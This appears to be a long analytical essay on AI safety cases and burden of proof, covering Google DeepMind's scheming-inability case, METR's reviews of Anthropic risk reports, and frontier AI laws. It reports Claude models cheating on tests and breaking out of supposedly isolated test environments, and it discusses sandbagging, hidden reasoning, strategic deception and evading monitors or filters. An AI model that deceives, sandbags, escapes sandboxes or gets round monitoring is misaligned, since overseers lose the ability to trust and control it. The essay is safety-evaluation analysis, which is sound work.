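Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the three threats behind the argument: sabotage of code, research and people's decisions. For example, a model trying to plant a flaw in a company's security software would need situational awareness to find out which code matters and who checks it, and stealth to get the flaw past those reviewers.

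Phuong and colleagues support the first premise partly by comparing models with employees. They argue that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. For situational awareness, they cite expert consensus.

Google DeepMind supports the second premise with five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests. In one stealth test, the model plays a customer support agent that can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but loses points if a separate system catches it. In one situational awareness test, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time, and the model can finish a long task only by noticing the limit and changing the setting.

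Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven situational awareness tests. On two stealth tests it did about as well as people, with success rates of about 44% and 35%. On its best situational awareness test, it gave itself access to more tools in 42% of 50 attempts. It never succeeded at eight of the situational awareness tests.

Those eight results are weaker evidence than they look. If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 6% on its success rate. A model that succeeds one time in fifty could still do harm if one success is enough and nobody notices the failures, but the argument treats each ability as something a model either has or lacks.

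### What a challenger has to refute

To refute the claim that the model lacks at least one of stealth and situational awareness, a challenger has to prove that it has both. If a decision-maker is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness, and the two are independent, he should be 96% sure that it lacks at least one.

The premise that harm needs both abilities, however, is false if even one route to severe harm needs only one of them. The either-or form therefore moves much of the burden of proof onto this premise. The reviewers' 20 objections fit this pattern. Eleven concern this premise, eight concern the claim that the model lacks one of the abilities, and one concerns the wording of the conclusion.

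However, refuting the premise doesn't refute the conclusion. Suppose the challenger proves that a model can do severe harm without stealth. If severe harm still requires situational awareness, and the model lacks it, the model still can't do severe harm. The safety case contains two arguments, either of which is enough to support the conclusion. One is that severe harm requires stealth, which the model lacks, and the other is that it requires situational awareness, which the model also lacks.

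Suppose someone is 90% sure that each ability is necessary and 80% sure that the model lacks each one, with all four claims independent. The argument as Phuong and colleagues wrote it then gives 78% confidence (0.81 × 0.96). Rearranging the same four claims into two separate legs, one for each ability, gives 92%, so Google DeepMind could have had a noticeably stronger case without new evidence.

A challenger has to defeat both legs of the rearranged argument. She could look for a route to harm that needs neither ability, or for a single reason to doubt both sets of tests, such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). If sandbagging accounts for half of the 20% doubt about each ability, confidence that the model lacks at least one of them falls from 96% to 89%.

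### How the review worked

Stephen Barrett led both the study of the cyber template and this review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review includes no reply from the company.

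The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to invent. They also followed Leveson's advice to try to show that the system was unsafe. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, then checked its scope and logic. They built a model of the system and brainstormed ways it could cause severe harm. Then they weighed the test results, looked for counterexamples and built three counter-cases.

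The reviewers would have expected the developer to do some of this work. Phuong and colleagues hadn't published a description of the system in use, so the reviewers wrote their own. It listed eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve the model's work. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model itself. This is a slight exaggeration, because the company ran the tests with extra software that helped the model plan and reflect. But that software is no substitute for the tools, permissions and stored information the model might have inside Google.

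### Gaps in the claims and the evidence

Phuong and colleagues never define severe harm. In another paper, Google DeepMind described it as harm serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" but left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The company could fix both problems with a few paragraphs, but until then the safety case's exact claim is unclear.

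The top-level claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is also broader than the argument for it because it isn't limited to scheming. The reviewers describe several routes to harm that involve no scheming. In one, a safety researcher tests the model using an account with too many privileges and an open internet connection, and the model copies passwords to an outside server. They think this would require hacking skill and long-range planning, while stealth and situational awareness would help but not be necessary. If so, showing that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness would not rule out this harm. Google DeepMind could limit the claim to scheming, but another safety case would then have to cover everything it left out.

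The reviewers rated how strongly the test results supported each claim, in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on them | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the situational awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
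| The model fails those tests | Moderate |
| It lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The evidence for the broad claims is weaker, partly because the tests resemble one another. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests depend on the model realising that it has to change a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. They found two of the five stealth tests informative, one that requires the model to cover its tracks and one that requires it to get forbidden content past a filter. The model did about as well as people on two of the stealth tests, and the reviewers treat those results as weak evidence against the claim that it lacks stealth.

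One of the three counter-cases challenges the tests on six grounds, including sandbagging. Another challenges the comparison with employees, because AI systems work faster, can produce more than people can review, and may all share the same flaw. The third is that the safety case relies entirely on testing the finished model and contains no evidence about how the company controls changes to the model, protects the test software from tampering, or resists commercial pressure. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about frontier safety cases in general.

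Some of these objections would defeat almost any AI safety case. The reviewers note, for example, that safety engineers typically require systems that could cause severe harm to have failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this through random testing would take about three billion tests without a failure. A regulator could reasonably decide that behavioural tests are never enough for such a system, but she would then have to reject every developer's case that relied on them. The objection is not evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro is more dangerous than other models.

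### Do accidents refute the premise?

The reviewers' main counterexamples to the claim that harm requires great stealth are two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million.

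Knight Capital's loss doesn't reach the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so by their definition it wasn't severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage did reach it, and it refutes one of the safety case's sub-claims as written: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". It less clearly refutes what Phuong and colleagues meant, because they were presumably thinking of people who want to cause harm, and a company might be good at catching saboteurs but bad at catching mistakes. A computer outage might also fall short of significantly harming humanity.

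Accidents are still relevant because a saboteur can imitate them. If a faulty update can get past a company's checks by accident, a deliberate fault that looks the same can get past them too. If a colleague catches the deliberate fault, it will look like an ordinary bug. A model could also try thousands of times, so a kind of fault that rarely gets through could be enough. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that AI agents may have more opportunities to cause harm than people do, and so need less stealth.

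A better counterexample may be the French bank Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only in passing. In 2008 it lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorised trades that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had hidden from its controls. Kerviel deliberately deceived the bank while under ordinary oversight, and the loss was well above $1 billion. Google DeepMind could reply that he was exceptionally stealthy, but it has no definition of "top human-level stealth" that would settle the question.

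None of these examples refutes the other leg, because everyone involved knew far more about their own workplace than the model may know about its setting. The reviewers answer that the setting can supply the missing knowledge. A coding assistant may have access to the company's code, security documents and notes from earlier sessions, which would leave it much less to work out for itself. This seems plausible, though the model would still have to use that information well. The reviewers also checked the papers that Phuong and colleagues cited on situational awareness. They concluded that the papers show situational awareness is a matter of degree and relevant to safety, but not that "basic" awareness is the minimum needed for severe harm.

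The reviewers recommend replacing "lacks at least one" with a claim that the model lacks both abilities. That change would be right if either ability alone were enough for severe harm. It would also restore the challenger's advantage, since she would need to show only that the model has one of them. With 80% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole claim would be 64% instead of 96%. But if stealth turns out to be unnecessary and situational awareness is still required, Google DeepMind should drop the claim about stealth and defend the one about situational awareness. Also requiring the model to lack stealth would then make the case harder to prove without making anyone safer.

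### Research paper or deployment case

The reviewers judged the paper by the standards for a safety case that supports a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one. There are good reasons to treat the paper as research. Its conclusion is about "model X" in "deployment Y", both placeholders. In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its approach to misalignment as exploratory, and said that its capability levels were illustrative and had no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

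Yet the company has relied on the argument when assessing later models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that this stronger model solved three of eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. The stealth total excludes a fifth test, which the company assumed the model could solve. Gemini 3 Pro got the same totals in November 2025. Outside testers also found that it had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind accepted that this might affect users in rare situations, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

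So by November the argument was giving the company a reason to worry less about evidence of deception. The company had updated the scores but still relied on the May paper for the premise that harm needs both abilities. Since April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has also required a risk assessment for any model that reaches a set level of stealth and situational awareness.

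It would be unfair to criticise an exploratory paper for lacking a hazard log or a formal risk target, and the reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. But stricter standards are fair when the company uses the paper's conclusion to discount a warning about a model it is releasing.

### Which objections would change a decision

Four person-months is probably more than a challenger needed to stop this safety case. The reviewers write that many of their findings were evident when they first read it. With closer contact, they could have rejected it early and asked for the missing documents. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had also already published ten of the 20 objections. A developer who admits weaknesses makes the challenger's job easier, so a regulator should be careful not to treat a long list of admitted doubts as worse than a short list from a less candid company.

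The effort needed to answer the objections varies much more. Google DeepMind could define severe harm in an afternoon, but it would need much longer to show that its staff and monitors would catch a model sabotaging its code. A red team could test this by secretly adding harmful changes to the model's work and counting how many get through. If many do, the model needs less stealth than the safety case assumes, and the company should restrict what the model can change until the checks improve.

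This objection matters more than most because the supposed inability argument depends on oversight. A model needs less stealth when people watch it less closely. The reviewers noticed on first reading that the case was partly a control argument, but they didn't have time to develop the point.

Sandbagging could also change a decision, because it affects both parts of the case. The reviewers demand proof that it didn't happen, which is probably too much to ask. The company could instead train a copy of the model to hide the two abilities and see whether its testers notice. It could also read the model's written reasoning in failed attempts for signs that it failed on purpose. This would be fairly easy, since Google DeepMind rated 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts as comprehensible, but it works only if the written reasoning reveals the model's real reasons.

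Other objections are unlikely to affect the decision by themselves. For example, the reviewers complain that the argument attaches evidence directly to claims without explaining the connection, as Feakins and colleagues did about the cyber template. Redrawing the diagram wouldn't make the model safer, but writing the missing explanations might reveal that some of the tests have little to do with sabotage inside Google.

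## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Google DeepMind gave its outside reviewers little more than a few clarifications. Anthropic has given much more help to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed five arguments from Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR agreed with the main conclusion every time, but found some of the arguments much less convincing.

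| Review | Claim under review | What METR could see | Verdict on the argument | Verdict on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one staff interview | Mostly adequate | Agrees |
| March 2026 | The same, for Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Several weak sub-claims | Agrees |
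| May 2026 | The risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research is very low | Report and some non-public material | Inadequate | Agrees, on other evidence |
| October 2026 | The risk from misalignment in Anthropic's July 2026 models is low | Internal version of the report only | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment | Agrees, as a best guess |
| November 2026 | The risk from automated research by the July 2026 models is low | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Doubts that the models were below an early warning threshold | Agrees |

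### The pilot

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the company might later take on. They define sabotage as harmful actions, such as altering the results of safety research, that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. They then apply these three general claims to nine possible pathways to catastrophe.

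METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an unusually useful way to challenge such a case. METR wrote down the assumptions it needed and asked Anthropic to confirm them. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for writing down bad intentions. Such penalties might have taught the model to leave those intentions out of its written reasoning, making that reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

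METR needed very little effort to find this error because Anthropic did the searching. METR also wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had managed to interview only one by publication.

An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, after Anthropic fixed some of the problems. The largest remaining disagreement was about hidden reasoning. METR thought it was possible, though unlikely, that Opus 4 could conceal bad aims without working through them in writing.

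### METR's severity scale

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6. METR graded each disagreement by its effect on the report's key conclusion:

- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the key conclusion.
- A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim or sub-claim but doesn't affect the key conclusion.
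- A critical issue is likely to affect the key conclusion.

METR found no critical issues. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* rested on four general claims, which METR rated as follows.

| Claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| 2. Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
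| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| 4. Its limited ability to reason covertly and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult, given the safeguards | Significant issues | Agree |

This scale removes most of the challenger's usual advantage, because an unsupported claim is critical only if it changes the reviewer's mind about the conclusion, which depends on what else the reviewer knows. If METR had excellent evidence of its own that a model was harmless, it would have no critical issue to report even if Anthropic submitted an empty report.

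The scale also grades issues one at a time. Suppose a reviewer starts 95% confident and finds six separate problems that each lower her confidence by three percentage points. She might not call any of them critical, yet together they lower her confidence to 77%. METR partly makes up for this by also rating the reasoning, the information provided and its own agreement for each main claim.

### Why one doubtful claim didn't sink the case

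METR had two main reasons for doubting Claim 3. Opus 4.6 might recognise that Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial, and outside testing had found some misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed. For example, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tests, compared with five for the previous model, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

Claim 2 is a null result, and Claim 3 is that the search behind it was reliable. If Claim 3 is poorly supported, the null result is weaker evidence, but Claims 1 and 4 still give separate reasons to expect little harm.

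Suppose that training of this kind has a 5% chance of producing a model with dangerous goals. If the assessment would expose such goals 80% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would expose them only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to only about 3.6%. Suppose also that a model with such goals would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, because its abilities are limited and there are safeguards. The overall risk is then about 0.05% in the first case and 0.18%, more than three times as high, in the second. Both figures fit the description "very low but not negligible".

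However, the claims aren't fully separate. METR only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about three of the eight pathways in this report, because the argument about them relied on the alignment assessment. In those three pathways, the model quietly does poor safety research, corrupts the training data of later models, or distorts decisions in governments.

METR also complained that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. METR rated this a minor issue, but it matters a lot to a challenger, because if she catches the model cheating, she can't tell whether that refutes the claim.

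### Evidence from outside the report

METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". Evidence of this kind can't support a decision to release a model, because it doesn't exist until after the release. Anthropic had left most of this kind of evidence out of the 2025 pilot so that the pilot's argument could also apply to later models.

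A few weeks of public use without apparent incident is also a null result, but it is stronger evidence against some dangers than others. If a model could suddenly do something spectacular, millions of users would probably have found out. METR most needed evidence about the three pathways on which it had reservations, but public use provides the weakest evidence there because all three are slow or hard to see. For example, a model could corrupt its successors' training data without anything going visibly wrong for months.

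Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. One involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. This break-in happened in a test and was far from a catastrophe, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote in March. But a serious incident went unnoticed for seven months, which makes a few weeks without known incidents less reassuring.

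METR relied on outside evidence even more in May. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. As METR had pointed out in March, three of them had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them, though it didn't know enough about the process to say how much.

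Even if none of the 16 employees had really said yes, that would have been weak evidence. The 95% upper limit on the share of similar employees who would say yes would still be 17%, and employees' opinions are only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

METR (2026) concluded in its May review that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

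METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate a whole field of research, as did the absence of any public reports of it doing so. METR therefore agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report, but would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report to go on. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was updated to account for changes Anthropic then planned to make to the text, but still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

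### Eight claims, sums and products

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and makes a more formal argument about misalignment. It focuses on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one that Anthropic used only internally. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

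Anthropic adds up five kinds of expected harm:

total risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment + harm by unlisted pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment.

Pervasive misalignment shows up across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment only in particular ones. The first three terms cover eight listed pathways. In these, a model does poor safety research or sabotages it, plants flaws in code or training data that help later models, escapes the company's control or runs without permission inside it, or undermines other AI developers or governments. Each of the three terms is a product:

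risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if nobody stops it × chance that nobody stops it.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nobody stops it | Chance that nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
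| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with the harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which keeps the term for unlisted pathways low. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Each term is a product, so the author needs only one very small factor to make a whole term small. But the terms are added together, so the challenger only has to show that one of them is large. If she thinks Anthropic has missed a pathway, she can see which term is too low, and good evidence about the other four can't make up for it. Apart from Claim 1, that term deserves the most suspicion, since the main support for Claim 7 is that Anthropic tried hard to think of other pathways. The pilot had listed a ninth pathway, in which a model leaks information to damage its developer.

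Claim 5 depends in part on a longer chain of inferences. For many of the threats, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably try to do harm more than once, that many of the attempts would probably happen where Anthropic is monitoring, that Anthropic would probably notice at least one, and that it would probably respond in time. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only about 41%.

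### If Claim 1 fails

Claim 1 doesn't appear in the table because it isn't about any one factor. It is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. At least four of the other claims depend on it:

- Claim 2 assumes that the misbehaviour Anthropic has seen isn't a sign of something worse that the models are hiding.
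- Claim 3 assumes that severe, pervasive misalignment would have shown up in earlier models or in the alignment assessment.
- Claim 4 makes much the same argument about context-dependent misalignment, with less confidence because it would show up less often.
- Claim 5 assumes that Anthropic would notice attempts to cause harm.

A reason to doubt Claim 1 is therefore a common-cause doubt that affects several factors at once. Suppose that, if Claim 1 is true, there is a 1% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment and a 20% chance that nobody would stop it, for an overall risk of 0.2%. If Claim 1 is false, clean test results are weaker evidence and monitoring works less well, so the chances might be 5% and 80%, for an overall risk of 4%. A reviewer who thinks there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false should put the overall risk at 0.58%, almost three times as high as if she were certain that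 Claim 1 is true.

If she first averaged each factor over the two possibilities, she would get 1.4% and 26%, which multiply to only 0.36%. That is too low because both factors are high in the same situation. Anyone who fills in Anthropic's formula with a single estimate per factor could make this mistake.

Some of the argument would still hold, because Anthropic also has reasons to think that its training is unlikely to produce severe misalignment, and a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic would lose most of its reasons for finding the absence of bad signs reassuring. The first limitation of the argument that Anthropic lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

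METR had been losing confidence in claims of this kind. In 2025 it "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. In March 2026 it was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from the assessment. By August, much of the case depended on a closely related claim about stronger models. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists, among the August document's topics, that Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to a lot of grading pressure. METR's questions had uncovered the same problem a year earlier. This pressure makes clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence for Claim 1.

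### Probably true, but not shown

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

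The last point is the most damaging. If Anthropic would have written much the same report about a dangerous model, the report's conclusion is weak evidence that the model is safe. If the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to be dangerous, the conclusion could stop being true within the next model or two.

In both its May and October reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that Anthropic had not shown it to be true. In May, METR was fairly sure of the conclusion because it had evidence of its own. In October, it agreed less firmly and gave little weight to much of what Anthropic had offered.

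Someone deciding whether to keep using Opus 4.6 should count all the evidence, whoever collected it. Withdrawing a model that METR has good reason to think is safe, just because Anthropic's survey was poor, would be silly. But METR's tests of Opus 4.6 won't apply to Anthropic's next model, so someone deciding whether to trust Anthropic's assessment of that model needs to know how good its argument for Opus 4.6 was. If the developer has the burden of persuasion, as Buhl and colleagues propose, the February section on automated research should have gone back to Anthropic for more work. This wouldn't have been harsh, since METR had already described the missing evidence.

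A reviewer who supplies the missing evidence herself becomes partly an author of the case, and nobody is left to challenge her part of it. METR's own tests may well be better than Anthropic's survey, but a second reviewer should check them too.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research by the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. The second conclusion may matter more. An early warning threshold is meant to give people time to act before the danger is serious, and they lose that time if they wait for proof that a model has crossed it. A plausible case that it has should therefore be enough reason to act, unless the developer can show otherwise.

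### Access, redactions and the veto

The terms of METR's reviews changed over the year. For the pilot, Anthropic checked METR's text before publication, on the informal understanding that it would look only for confidential information, and made no changes. In March, Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review, a right METR hoped to remove in future. It still had that right for the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had agreed to the work under the older terms and saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything.

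A company's power to block a review can make the review less informative even if the company never uses it. Readers see only the reviews that the company allows, so if it would have blocked a very unfavorable one, a favorable one is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic reduced this problem in March by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had not appeared.

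On 15 October Anthropic announced much wider access for METR. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that six METR staff got company hardware, a place to work, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic gave up any veto over whether METR could publish its risk analysis, but kept the right to redact non-public information.

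Redactions became a much bigger problem as METR's access widened. In March, Anthropic had removed five passages from its public report, and METR thought that publishing them would have had some downside for the company without telling the public much. In October, METR saw examples that were missing from the public version and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

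That reason is plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to three times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the increase. Details of how Anthropic achieved this acceleration would be valuable to its competitors.

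An outside challenger can't check the most important evidence for METR's findings. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than leaving the omissions unacknowledged, but METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another reviewer might have read it differently, and the public has no way to find out. A second group with the same access could help, even if it published only whether it agreed.

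### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR isn't independent, it doesn't have enough staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

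The evidence about independence comes largely from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.

METR's record partly answers this criticism. In May it said publicly that Anthropic hadn't made its case, and in October, after Gyges wrote, it said the company's methods were far from adequate. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish either statement. But METR has agreed with the main conclusion all five times. An honest reviewer would do that if the risks were low, and a reviewer reluctant to cause a friend serious trouble might do the same. The record doesn't yet show which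 kind of reviewer METR is, because METR hasn't reviewed a model that turned out to be dangerous.

The complaint about staffing is also fair. Six people can't read everything at a company that searched about 481 million transcripts when it investigated its own security incidents. They have to choose where to look, and must often rely on information from Anthropic's staff and models.

Gyges is clearly right about authority. A bank can't end its supervisor's access, whereas Anthropic offered this access voluntarily and could withdraw it. The new terms removed the veto but didn't give METR power to stop a release or demand a better argument.

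METR still has some use as a check. Its questions in 2025 led Anthropic to correct a mistaken statement about how it had trained its models. Anthropic also found the January break-in while collecting transcripts for METR, after its own earlier search had missed it. METR's request brought the incident to light without METR having to find it or have any power over the company.

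## Who must prove what under AI laws and company policies

The EU, California and New York all let developers release a frontier model without first convincing an official that it is safe. The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring this, since it asks developers to justify each release, but they judge the justification themselves. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. Two American proposals from 2026 would let the federal government block a model, but only if the government shows that the model is dangerous. They are the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, and a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October.

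| Rule | What the developer must produce | Who must persuade whom | Standard | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Reasons why the risks are acceptable | The developer must satisfy itself, and later perhaps the European Commission | The developer's own criteria, with a safety margin | The developer should not go ahead |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A safety framework and the results of risk assessments | The state must persuade a court that the developer broke the disclosure rules or its own framework | Ordinary civil standard | The model stays available |
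| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Records and access for a licensed verifier | The Secretary of Commerce must justify blocking a model | "Adequate evidence" of an imminent catastrophic risk | A first order lapses within 45 days |
| Anthropic's draft (proposed) | Access for an evaluator | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | An imminent risk, which the court judges for itself | The court doesn't block the model |

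### Europe, California and New York

The EU code of July 2025 has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties under the AI Act. A signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It reports its reasons to the Commission's AI Office, and these must include a safety margin for doubts such as whether the testers brought out the model's full abilities. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold, which are in effect defeaters of its own case.

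In principle, this puts the burden of persuasion on the developer, as Buhl and colleagues propose, but the developer first has to persuade only itself, using criteria it chose. The Commission doesn't approve the report before release, though since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers and ask them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can ask for new safeguards only if its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, so by that stage much of the burden has moved to the Commission.

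Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk for a model. To win a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the state's attorney general has to show, for example, that the developer made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or ignored its own framework. A developer could publish a report admitting that it can't tell whether its model is dangerous, release the model anyway, and break no rule unless its framework ruled that out.

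A developer that promises less can therefore be held accountable for less. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, accuses Anthropic of writing a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding commitments on models it uses only internally. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei defends that framework as necessary for flexibility. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

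The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the state could have challenged a release even if the developer had disclosed everything. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across several states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

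### When Washington could block a model

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to two House committees in July, according to LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether they keep catastrophic risk acceptable. "Acceptable" means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will fix any faults, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether those fixes are enough.

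A bad report wouldn't stop a model by itself. The bill would fine developers for refusing access or misleading the government, but not for running an unacceptable risk. Later regulations could still require corrective action.

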